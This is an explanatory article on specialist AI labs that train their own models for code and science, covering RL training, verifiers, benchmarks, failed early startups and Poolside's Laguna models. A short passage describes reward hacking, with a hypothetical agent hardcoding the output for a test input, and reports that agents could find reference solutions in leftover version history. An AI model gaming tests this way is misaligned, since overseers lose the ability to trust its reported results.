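# Specialist AI labs that train their own models for code and science

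## What specialist AI labs are and how they train models

A specialist AI lab is a company that trains its own large models mainly for one domain, such as software engineering, mathematical proof, materials research or biology. Poolside and Magic set out to do this for code, Periodic Labs for materials, and Harmonic and Axiom for mathematics. Several biotechnology companies do it for proteins and genomes. A general lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models for many uses and competes to have the most capable model overall, a position the industry calls the frontier.

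Many companies that sell AI products belong to neither group and instead write software around a model they rent from a general lab. Such a company can later become a specialist lab. Cursor, which makes a code editor, sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models long before it developed its own, according to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. By then both suppliers also competed with Cursor and offered cheap flat-rate plans, which left it little room on price, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source Kimi K2.5* (2026).

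### The stages of training

A simple bug fix can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose a program has a function, `median`, that sorts a list of numbers and returns the middle item. It works for [4, 1, 7], but for [1, 3] it returns 3 instead of the correct median, 2. A user reports the bug, and a language model has to fix it.

The model takes in the report and the code as tokens, which are short chunks of text; a line such as `return s[len(s)//2]` comes to about ten. The context window, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, limits how much of a large program it can use. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and they determine which token comes out next. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Poolside's Laguna M.1 has 225.8 billion parameters and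 uses 23.4 billion of them per token, according to the company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

To do the repair, the model also needs an agent harness, the software that lets it read files, run commands and use tools over many steps. The test set-up, including the harness, can change results a good deal. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that an open model, Kimi K2.5, scored 65.1% on a software repair benchmark when Cursor's research team ran it in Cursor's own harness. Moonshot, the Chinese company that made the model, had reported 73.0% on the same benchmark.

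Training starts with pre-training, the longest stage. The network processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. This produces a base model, which can continue a half-written program but does not reliably follow instructions. Even a coding specialist uses plenty of ordinary text at this stage. Raw code made up 30.6% of the mix for Laguna XS.2, M.1's smaller counterpart, and web pages made up 25.2%.

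Everything after that is post-training. It often begins with mid-training on a smaller, more selective body of text. Poolside used about 60 billion tokens for this stage, compared with more than 30 trillion for pre-training. Labs draw the boundaries between stages differently, and Cursor calls its large stage of extra training on code "continued pretraining". The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. For the `median` bug, an example would be the full record of a session in which an agent opens the file, reproduces the error, changes the code to average the two middle numbers, and runs the tests again.

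In the last stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model has to do such jobs itself. Each job comes as a training environment: a task packaged with the software it runs in and a verifier, which is an automatic check of the answer. Here the verifier would be two tests, one for [1, 3] and one for [4, 1, 7]. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In a simple version of the method, the training program subtracts from each reward the average *b* of the other attempts' rewards, which gives the attempt's advantage:

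*A* = *r* − *b*

If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempt's tokens more likely and the failed attempts' tokens less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Poolside therefore drops tasks that its starting model always or never solves, and a specialist lab needs a steady supply of tasks that its model solves only some of the time.

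Most of the computing goes into the attempts. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on software repairs, using four times as many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the computing) for the attempts as for the parameter updates. The attempts still took 81.8% of the running time.

Cursor's team tested its model on tasks held back from training and found that reinforcement learning raised both the average score over all attempts and the best score out of several attempts. Some researchers argue that this kind of training only makes a model more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally, but the rise in the best score suggests that it can also add ability. If this holds more widely, it matters to firms that invest mainly in post-training, but the evidence comes from one company's model and partly from that company's own test.

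Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing the intended task. An agent could add a line to `median` that returns 2 whenever the list is [1, 3]. Both tests would pass, but the function would still be wrong for [1, 5]. Real cases are often subtler. Poolside's team found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used allowed some cheating, because an agent could find the reference solution in leftover version history or on the web.

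### Three ways into the business

A company can train a model from scratch, continue training a model whose parameters another firm has published, or build a model that handles scientific data instead of language.

Training from scratch requires a lab to spend the most before it has anything to sell. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its total arithmetic operations by the number a GPU achieves in an hour, then multiplying by the GPU's hourly price. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for Laguna M.1. If GPUs reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, as Denain and Wu assume, pre-training would have cost between $5 million and $24 million and taken three to eight weeks on the 6,144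 GPUs that Poolside used.

The final training run accounts for a small share of spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took 23% of $141 million and 12% of $216 million, over roughly a year each. If Poolside's share fell in the same range, the research computing behind M.1 would have cost very roughly $20 million to $250 million, before salaries. That is small next to a general lab's budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, presumably including the cost of serving customers.

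If most of a lab's spending goes on finding out what works, a company that learns this from others may be able to spend less on research. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax fits the idea, Z.ai does not, and there are only three companies to compare. A lab that trains from scratch doesn't need anyone's permission to use its base model, but it depends on a supply of chips and on investors who will fund the next training run before the last one has earned much. It may still use other developers' models, as Poolside did when it had an open model generate some of its worked examples.

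A lab that further trains another firm's model starts from open weights, which are parameters published for anyone to download, run and alter. Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5. This approach avoids the cost of pre-training and the risk of the run going wrong. Poolside's team, for example, had to deal with several instabilities while pre-training M.1. The total cost can still range from small to very large. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor's own training, which would be more than five times the amount used for the base model.

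A firm that builds on open weights depends on their publisher, which can stop releasing them or change the licence. Cursor got access through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor says it is now training a much larger successor from scratch with the general lab SpaceXAI, so a firm can start from an open base and later move to training from scratch.

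A model for scientific data takes in protein sequences, DNA or the positions of atoms, and predicts a property or proposes a new sequence or structure. It need not learn to write or converse, so its training run can be much smaller than a language model's, and a larger share of the money may go to measurements. Public databases are open to every competitor, but a company's own data may give it an advantage that others cannot easily copy or buy. To produce that data, the company needs a laboratory or partners who have one, and it then depends on the pace and quality of that laboratory's work.

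### How each field checks an answer

Reinforcement learning works only where something can score a model's attempts, so the domains differ most in their verifiers. The times and costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Domain | Verifier | Time per check | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Test suite | Seconds to minutes | Computing | Rejects correct code or accepts incomplete code |
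| Mathematics | Proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Computing | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
| Materials | Making and measuring a sample | Hours to weeks | Equipment, supplies, staff | Impure samples, ambiguous readings |
| Biology | Laboratory test, later a clinical trial | Days to years | Equipment, staff, patients | Noise; results in cells may fail in people |

Software tests are fast, and a lab can run huge numbers of them at once. Each cluster of Cursor's training platform can start more than 500 separate coding environments per second. But the tests can be unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 hard tasks from a widely used set of 500, in which engineers found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required details that the task description left out. One imported a function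 called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests accepted incomplete fixes. Leniency is arguably a worse fault than strictness in training, because a test that accepts a wrong answer teaches the model to give it, while a test that rejects every correct answer mostly wastes a task.

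Mathematics has the most dependable verifier. A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check line by line, and a sound checker will reject any invalid step. The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant, so a person still has to read the statement. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, credit progress in mathematics and program search to checking that is almost instant and uses few resources. Software in these fields can generate many candidate solutions and score each one, which has led to better bounds on some decades-old problems.

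Each test in biomedicine has been described as "slow, costly, and partially informative". Materials research has a similar problem, because someone has to make a compound before anyone can measure it. Physical tests are therefore too expensive for a model that needs thousands of scored attempts. One remedy is to score most candidates in a computer simulation and test only the best in the lab, though the results depend on how accurate the simulation is. Another is the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

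A specialist in code or mathematics makes fast progress but has little protection from competitors, because anyone with enough computing power, including a general lab, can run a test suite or a proof checker. Laboratory results accumulate slowly, but they offer more protection because a competitor cannot download them unless their owner publishes them.

### What the coding benchmarks measure

SWE-bench and its successors give a model a problem from the history of a real software project and the code as it stood before developers solved it. Hidden tests check whether the model's change solves the problem without breaking anything else, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

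Terminal-Bench gives an agent a written instruction and a command line inside a sealed-off computing environment, and a test suite checks the result. It measures whether agents can finish whole jobs, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system.

Benchmark versions differ so much that a score means little unless the version is given. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python, while the public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 in four programming languages. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), and version 4.1 has 66, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Difficulty can also change greatly between versions. In results from the Terminal-Bench team, Anthropic's Fable 5 model scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on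 version 3.0.

High scores can also reflect memorization. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Cursor's researchers also say that public tasks are too small and too neatly described. They built CursorBench from their own engineers' sessions. Its median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and has a far shorter description. These tasks are closer to daily work, but Cursor also trains one of the models it tests on them.

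The history of these companies raises two questions. The first is whether a lab with a narrow focus can reach the frontier and stay there while competing with general labs that have far larger budgets. Cursor's team attributes its results to matching training closely to the work its users do. The Batch sees a lasting place for fast, cheap specialist models, but observes that new ones for software have become rarer as general models took the market. The second question is what risks narrow focus brings, especially when it succeeds. A model that is good at software engineering is good at much of the work of building AI, and Poolside already uses agents to design and run experiments for its own model training.

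## Early AI coding and automated-science companies

Companies tried to automate programming and laboratory work well before large language models were good at either. Most of the companies described here have since closed or been sold. Common explanations are that the models were too weak, customers would not pay, laboratory work stayed expensive at scale, and good results did not become products.

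### Coding assistants before the large models

Adam Smith founded Kite in San Francisco in 2014 to build what the company called an "artificial pair programmer". Programmers added it to their editor, and it suggested how to finish the code they were typing. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI programming startup Kite raises $10M to make developers more productive* (2019), Kite collected public Python code from GitHub and converted it into abstract syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. In the line `return s[len(s)//2]`, for example, the division is inside the index, which is inside the return statement. Models trained on these trees captured some of the code's purpose, enough to complete common patterns.

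Kite released a private version in April 2016 and a public one in March 2017, according to VentureBeat. The public version relied on Kite's servers until early 2019, when the company moved the processing to users' own computers. By then it had about 30,000 users and had raised $17 million. In May 2020, it introduced a paid plan and switched to deep learning. Kite eventually reached 500,000 monthly users while spending almost nothing on marketing.

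Hardly any of this turned into revenue. In a closing post on Kite's website, dated November 16, 2022, Smith gave two reasons for the failure. One was that the company had been "10+ years too early". Even the best models could not take account of "non-local context", meaning the parts of a program outside the passage being edited. Such a model might complete the `median` function without information about the other files that call it. Smith thought a reliable tool might cost more than $100 million to build, about six times what Kite had raised by 2019.

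The other reason was commercial. Smith concluded that individual developers do not pay for tools. Their managers might, but only for a distinct new capability, and making programmers 18% faster did not persuade them. Kite had hired its engineers, built the product and found users, in that order, before it tried to charge. It considered moving into code search, but after seven years the team was too tired to start again.

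This is a founder's account, written afterwards, and it may leave things out. The paid version also had to compete with Kite's free one, which had most of the same functions, according to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*. GitHub Copilot, the assistant that GitHub built with OpenAI, came too late to explain Kite's failure. By June 2021, when GitHub revealed Copilot, Kite's website already listed its product as "temporarily unavailable".

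Tabnine, an Israeli company founded in 2013, lasted longer by concentrating on business customers. It now sells only enterprise plans, including private installations, according to Real Python's *Tabnine*. In February 2026 it put its Enterprise Context Engine, which gives AI tools information about a customer's own code, on general release (du Toit 2026, *February Recap*). Its website was also advertising an event called "Make Claude Better", so at least part of its business had become improving a general lab's model. In July 2026 Tricentis, which makes software-testing tools, bought Tabnine for an estimated tens of millions of dollars, according to CTech's *Tricentis acquires Israeli AI startup Tabnine*.

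David Luan and several other researchers founded Adept in 2022 to build agents that operate ordinary desktop software. For example, a recruiter could ask an agent to find candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a customer database. Adept trained its own language and vision models for this and raised more than $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

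In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and four other Adept co-founders, who are named in an internal memo published in GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Amazon took about two thirds of Adept's staff, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. In a blog post quoted by PYMNTS, Adept said its original plan to build both general-purpose models and a product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". The remaining employees dropped that plan and worked only on agents.

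### Laboratories run by robots

A working system for automated science existed before any of these companies. In 2009, a team led by Ross King at Aberystwyth University reported on Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied baker's yeast. Adam's software proposed which genes might produce certain enzymes, its robots grew yeast strains that lacked those genes, and the software used the growth measurements to test its proposals. Arias and Taylor's *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button* describes Adam as the first system to make a new scientific discovery without human input. The task suited a machine because Adam could repeat one kind of measurement thousands of times.

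Zymergen tried to build a business on a similar loop. Its robots made genetic changes to microbes, grew the altered strains and measured what they produced, and its software used the results to choose the next changes. The company began in 2013 and aimed to replace petroleum-based materials with biological ones. According to an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Zymergen Inc* (2024), it had raised more than $800 million from private investors by the autumn of 2020. By then it was spending its cash quickly, and its only product ready to sell, a transparent touchscreen film called Hyaline, had not yet earned anything.

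Zymergen had planned to wait for substantial revenue from its Hyaline film before listing on the stock market, but it listed early, in April 2021, and raised about $530 million. In its prospectus, the company estimated the display market for Hyaline at over $1 billion. More than 99% of that figure came from rigid touch sensors and fingerprint readers. Customers had already rejected the film for these uses as too expensive, unnecessary or both. The finance team had assumed a price of $100 per square meter in these markets, where the leading films sold for about $20. The sales team estimated the whole display market at $42 million to $100 million.

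Zymergen's sales team first produced cautious revenue forecasts. After the finance team asked for higher ones, the sales team added about $740 million to its projections for 2022 to 2025. The finance team then raised the numbers again, and the company described them to analysts as "conservative". Meanwhile, at least three large customers dropped out of the near-term sales forecast because of technical problems and delays, and another chose a competitor's film.

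On August 3, 2021, Zymergen announced that it expected no product revenue that year and very little the next. Its shares fell by about 76%. In November it dropped Hyaline and all but one of its other products. Ginkgo Bioworks, a rival biotechnology company, bought Zymergen in October 2022 in a deal that valued it at about $300 million. Investors had put in more than $1.3 billion. Zymergen filed for bankruptcy a year later. It agreed to pay a $30 million penalty, according to NYU Law, without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. The regulator's order deals with what Zymergen told investors, so it gives little evidence about how well the robots worked. Ginkgo evidently found them useful and now sells automation carts that Zymergen first developed.

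Cloud laboratories sold access to their robots. Max Hodak founded Transcriptic in 2012 to let customers specify experiments through a website and have machines carry them out, with people doing the steps that weren't automated. The company became Strateos after a merger and in 2021 raised $56.1 million from investors including the drug maker Eli Lilly. In April 2023 it announced that it would focus on building automated laboratories at customers' sites. It shut down the same year, according to the 2026 essay *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, which draws on interviews with people in the business, including Hodak.

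Emerald Cloud Lab, its closest competitor, is still operating, with about 170 employees. Arias and Taylor moved some of their work on DNA structures to Emerald and give an unusually detailed account of using it. Human operators load and connect many of the instruments, and The Guardian reported that most of these operators had come from Amazon. The researchers lost valuable samples to software errors and mishandling by operators. When a result looked wrong, they often had to repeat the experiment many times to find out whether the chemistry, the machine or a person was responsible. Emerald had only one suitable instrument for some procedures, so the researchers could not run many samples in parallel. It also could not use the custom solutions they needed for a routine separation technique.

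A graduate student had a better experience at Emerald, reproducing three years of laboratory work in about three weeks, a science dean at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal. But the student already knew which experiments worked, and repeating such experiments is the easiest case for automation. Emerald was also expensive. A contributor to the forum discussion *What's holding back outsourcing to cloud labs* put its charges at $24,000 to $49,000 a month, compared with $3,000 to $4,000 to rent a bench with standard equipment. The bench rental doesn't include Emerald's instruments or operators, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but Emerald's charges would still be a large expense for a small research group.

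### Drug discovery

BenevolentAI and Exscientia, both British, used AI to find drugs and then had to test them in people. BenevolentAI had an early success in February 2020, when its researchers used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug owned by Eli Lilly, as a possible COVID-19 treatment. Later trials supported the idea, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved that use in May 2022. BenevolentAI's own leading candidate, a cream for eczema, failed to reduce itching or inflammation in a trial that reported in April 2023. The company had listed in Amsterdam a year earlier at a value of about €1.5 billion. It cut about half its staff within weeks of the result, and in 2025 it left the stock exchange and merged into a private company.

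Exscientia's main selling point was speed. With the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, it designed a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder in under twelve months, a process the partners said usually took four and a half years. Human trials began in 2020, but Sumitomo dropped the compound after the first stage. Exscientia raised roughly $500 million around its 2021 listing, and in 2023 it stopped work on a cancer drug of its own. Recursion, an American company in the same field, bought Exscientia in November 2024. Exscientia had probably shortened the design stage, but faster design did little to improve the odds that a compound would work in patients.

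### Which obstacles better models have removed

For code, better models have removed the technical obstacle that Smith described. An agent can now search a whole project, edit several files and run the tests. Smith's judgment that Kite was "10+ years too early" was about right, counting from its founding in 2014. His $100 million guess also looks reasonable, since it falls within the rough range given earlier for the research computing behind Poolside's Laguna M.1. Money remains an obstacle, at least for firms that train from scratch. Adept raised about four times Smith's figure and still gave up on general-purpose models because of the cost.

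Customers' reluctance to pay for coding tools largely disappeared once the tools were good enough. More than 1.2 million developers tried Copilot before GitHub began charging $10 a month for it in June 2022, according to Silicon Republic's *AI-assisted coding start-up Kite sunsets after failing to take flight* (2022). By January 2024, GitHub's owner, Microsoft, reported 1.3 million paid subscribers. Some were individuals, which counts against Smith's view that developers never pay, but employers bought many of the subscriptions. Kite's weak model and its lack of revenue were probably connected. If one in twenty of its users had paid Copilot's price, it would have earned about $3 million a year, far too little to fund the model it needed. Tabnine's modest sale price suggests that an early specialist can also fail to benefit once customers are willing to pay.

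Hyaline is a different case because its customers could already buy a film for a fifth of the price Zymergen had assumed. A better model would have helped only if it had led to a film that was cheaper or did something new.

The cost of laboratory work depends on how often a lab repeats the same procedure. If setting up a robot for a procedure costs *S*, each run costs *c*, and the lab performs *n* runs, then

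*cost per run* = *S*/*n* + *c*

In an example from the essay on lab robotics, an engineer spends 40 hours on set-up at $100 an hour, so *S* is $4,000. This adds 40 cents to each run over 10,000 runs, but $80 over 50 runs, where a person with a pipette is often cheaper. Laboratory costs therefore fall with scale only when the work is repeated, and research procedures tend to change from week to week. This explains the trouble at the cloud laboratories better than the trouble at Zymergen, where the published record points mainly to a product that too few customers wanted.

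Language models can reduce *S*. Several startups use software to turn a scientist's written instructions into commands for a robot. If that cut the engineer's 40 hours to one, the set-up cost over 50 runs would drop from $80 a run to $2. Language models reduce *c* much less, because it includes chemicals, equipment and supervision, and they cannot make cells grow faster. The clearest successes still involve repetition. In early 2026 Ginkgo and OpenAI used the automation carts to test 36,000 conditions over six rounds, to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. Governments have begun to share the cost of automation. The US National Science Foundation awarded $20 million to Boston University (2026) to help create a national network of cloud laboratories. Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are betting that they can keep robots busy with experiments chosen by their own models.

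Better models have helped least with the last obstacle, turning results into products. Researchers may use them to find more promising compounds and drop poor ones earlier, but a drug still needs trials in patients, and a material still has to pass customers' tests and sell at a price they will pay.

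## Poolside: learning from running code

Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, and Eiso Kant founded Poolside in San Francisco in 2023, the year after Kite closed. They set out to train their own models for software engineering and regarded code as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work. In *First Code, Then AGI*, Bronsdon (2025) interviewed them about the idea that the usual approach to AGI skips the step of deep specialization. According to Air Street Press' *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1*, Kant argued in 2024, when some people thought deep learning was reaching its limits, that models would keep improving through reinforcement learning on code, more computing when they are used, and faster experiments.

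For its first three years, Poolside worked mostly for governments and other customers that need a model to run inside their own secure networks. It first released a model to the general public in April 2026.

### What running code adds to text

Poolside argues in *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) that most writing "records the answer, not the thinking that got there", and bets that reinforcement learning can recover the thinking. A public repository may contain the corrected `median` function, for example, but it rarely contains the wrong guesses and failed test runs that led to it. A model that runs its own code gets an error message or a test result after each try. Nobody has to write that feedback beforehand, and the model can produce as much of it as the company can pay for.

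Poolside still depends heavily on text. Its Laguna models learned from about 27 trillion different tokens before they ran any code. They then imitated recorded sessions, and about 75% of the tokens at that stage came from coding. They learned from execution feedback last, on tasks that mostly began as code written by people. Poolside says it is still developing the idea of recovering the missing thinking.

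### From public commits to training tasks

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes how Poolside's pipeline turns commits from public repositories into training environments. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, usually with a short description. For each commit, the pipeline takes the code as it stood before the change, a statement of the problem, and the tests that came with the change. It hides the tests from the model and keeps the developer's change as the reference solution.

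The pipeline then runs the tests once on the reference solution, which has to pass, and once on an empty solution, which changes nothing and has to fail. If a developer corrected `median` but added a test only for [4, 1, 7], which the old code already passes, the empty solution would pass too and the pipeline would discard the task. If the developer had instead added a test for [1, 3], which the old code fails, the pipeline would keep it. Poolside also filters by the repository's popularity and code quality, and sometimes keeps only one task per repository for variety. About 236,000 commits yielded 30,000 to 60,000 tasks, or roughly 13% to 25%.

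This check takes little compute and needs no human reader, but it tries only two of the possible solutions, so it can miss tests that are too lenient or too strict, like those OpenAI found in public benchmarks. Poolside does not give an error rate for its own tasks.

To run a task, the model needs a working copy of the program and the other software the program relies on. Poolside keeps these in containers, sealed-off environments that it can start and delete quickly. Its platform covers about a million repositories, with several thousand containers running at any moment. Many old projects do not build without repairs, so agents increasingly write the set-up instructions.

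For Laguna S 2.1, released in July 2026, the collection grew to 409,000 environments, including 168,000 for ordinary software engineering and 83,000 for command-line work. The largest set of software tasks reproduced about 38,000 real commits from 17,000 repositories. In other tasks, the model had to fix bugs that Poolside had planted, rebuild deleted files, or install an unfamiliar program and get its tests running. Poolside bought some of the environments from outside vendors, which may affect whether rivals can assemble a similar collection.

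### How an attempt earns its reward

Each attempt starts in a fresh container. The model works through the same agent harness that Poolside gives its customers, so training and use involve the same tools. When the attempt ends, a series of checks runs in a fixed order, and the first one that fails sets the reward:

| Check, in order | Reward |
|---|---|
| Malformed tool call or message | −0.1 |
| Model stops before a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
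| Attempt runs out of time or steps | 0 |
| Hidden tests fail | 0 |
| Hidden tests pass | 1 |

Any step whose tool call causes an error gets a further penalty of −0.05, applied only to that step's tokens. An agent that tries to open a missing file early on and then fixes the bug is penalized slightly for that step but still gets the full reward for the attempt.

The model receives a lower reward for giving up early than for trying and failing, which encourages it to keep working. If three of four equally long attempts fail the tests and the other quits at once, the model would learn nothing from the group with rewards of only 0 and 1. With these penalties, the attempt that quit has an advantage of −0.1 and each of the others has +0.03, which slightly favors persistence. The large rewards still come only from the tests, which give no partial credit and don't identify the step that went wrong.

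A script grades command-line tasks by inspecting the final state of the container. The model also uses code to solve mathematics problems, which count as correct only if the final number matches. Poolside includes these to keep the model's general reasoning from declining. Poolside picks harder tasks more often, in proportion to the share of the starting model's attempts that failed. A task that the starting model failed three times in four comes up three times as often as one it failed once in four.

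Customers also give agents standing instructions, such as a ban on certain tools. Without training on these, Poolside's models tended to stop following them during reinforcement learning, and over half of the agent tasks received no reward because the model broke an instruction before its code was tested. The team added extra instructions to its worked examples. This raised the share of instructions the model followed and, less predictably, also improved its coding.

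### The training update

The simple advantage formula given earlier compares each attempt with the plain average of the others. Poolside weights that average by length. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ and contains *w*ᵢ tokens written by the model, then

*b*ᵢ = (sum of *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ) / (sum of *w*ⱼ), taken over all attempts *j* except *i*

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ

Statisticians call this a leave-one-out baseline, because each attempt's own reward stays out of the average that it has to beat. Suppose that four attempts at one task have these results:

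| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 20,000/70,000 = 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0 | 30,000/60,000 = 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000/50,000 = 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1 | 10,000/60,000 = 0.17 | 0.83 |

Without the weights, both successes would get 0.67 and both failures −0.67. With them, the longer success counts for more than the shorter one, and the longer failure counts more against the model. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so the 30,000-token failure would otherwise have an especially large effect on the parameters. The weighted baseline brings the total upward and downward pushes closer to balance.

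The advantages then enter the loss, the quantity that training tries to make smaller:

*loss* = −average of [clip(*p*/*q*, 0, 5) × *A* × log *p*]

Here *p* is the probability the current model gives a token, and *q* is the probability the model gave it when it wrote the attempt. If *A* is positive, raising *p* lowers the loss, so the token becomes more likely, and if *A* is negative, it becomes less likely.

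The ratio *p*/*q* corrects for changes in the model since it made an attempt. Coding sessions vary a lot in length, and GPUs would sit idle if training had to wait for the slowest one. Poolside therefore runs the sessions and the training separately, so the model has often changed by the time an attempt reaches the training program. If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it and has 20% now, the ratio is 2 and the token gets double weight. If its probability had risen from 1% to 10%, the ratio would be 10, and clipping would reduce it to 5 to stop a few unusual tokens from dominating an update. The lower limit of 0 has no effect, since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

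After every two updates, Poolside sends the new parameters to the machines that generate attempts. It uses two to three times as many GPUs for generating attempts as for training. It planned to discard any attempt more than ten updates old, but none were that old in the final runs. The team chose this training method after comparing it with two common alternatives, GRPO and GSPO, and finding that it gave the best mix of final scores and stability.

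### The Model Factory and the five-week build

Poolside calls its internal system for building models the Model Factory. Researchers write every experiment as code in one shared repository, and the system records the data, settings and earlier models each experiment used. A researcher can trace a model's training data back to the original documents, or rerun a colleague's experiment with one change. Research and production use the same components, so moving a successful idea into a large training run can be as simple as changing a setting.

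Much of the Factory handles routine work. Poolside wrote its own program for assigning jobs to machines after the previous one began taking tens of minutes per job, and the new one takes less than a minute. Another program replaces broken machines and restarts training from the last saved copy. During a large run, groups of GPUs hold duplicate copies of the model, and the Factory regularly checks that the copies are identical. One check exposed a machine that had been making arithmetic errors without reporting a fault and had done subtler damage in earlier runs. According to Poolside's *The Model Factory*, experiments that used to take weeks to schedule now run in under an hour.

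The Factory also helps choose the training data. For each study, a tool called AutoMixer trains about 60 small models on different mixtures of web text, code, mathematics and other material. It then predicts how a new mixture would affect each skill. In a trial, a larger model scored 43% higher on one coding test with the recommended mixture than with one chosen by hand, but slightly lower on tests of common sense.

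The main evidence for the Factory is Laguna XS.2. Kant and Warner (2026) announced it and the larger Laguna M.1 on April 28 in *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1*, and reported that pre-training of XS.2 had begun only five weeks earlier. About 60 people worked on the two models. M.1 had finished pre-training at the end of 2025, and the team changed its approach for XS.2 in response to M.1's problems. It had filtered web pages so strictly for M.1 that too little good material remained, and the model saw some of it too many times. For XS.2, the team threw out only clear noise and ranked the rest. It also changed how the model handles long inputs and fixed the numerical errors that had destabilized M.1. XS.2 then trained without further instability.

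Five weeks is fast, but XS.2 activates only 3 billion parameters per token, about an eighth as many as M.1, so each token takes about an eighth of the computing. The five weeks also exclude the experiments and data work done before pre-training began. Better evidence for the Factory came in July with Laguna S 2.1, which activates 8 billion of its 118 billion parameters. Poolside began training it on 4,096 GPUs on May 22 and released it 60 days later.

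### Scores against rivals

M.1 was a respectable open model in the spring of 2026, though not a leading one. It solved 74.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 49.2% of SWE-Bench Pro and 45.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It beat Devstral 2, from the French company Mistral, on every test where both had scores. Poolside's description of M.1 as "competitive" with the best open models of its size was generous, because M.1 trailed Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all four benchmarks Poolside used, and DeepSeek's model activates fewer parameters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from a general lab, scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 59.1% on Terminal-Bench.

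S 2.1 did much better. The table gives scores in percent as of July 21, 2026. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, uses far larger tasks than the other two benchmarks. Its reference fixes change an average of 668 lines across seven files, according to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
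| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion (8 billion) | 70.2 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 56.4 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 64.0 | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| Tencent Hy3 | 295 billion (21 billion) | 71.7 | 57.9 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | undisclosed | 80.0 | 61.5 | 53.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (50 billion) | 88.3 | – | 69.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 88.0 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
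| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 88.8 | – | 73.0 |

S 2.1 was very strong for its size, beating open models with five to fourteen times as many parameters. It scored 40.4% on DeepSWE, compared with 30% for Sonnet 4.6, the Anthropic model that M.1 had trailed in April. The leading models were still about 18 points ahead on Terminal-Bench and more than 30 ahead on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE gap is probably more informative, because many models now score well on the older tests, which narrows the differences between them.

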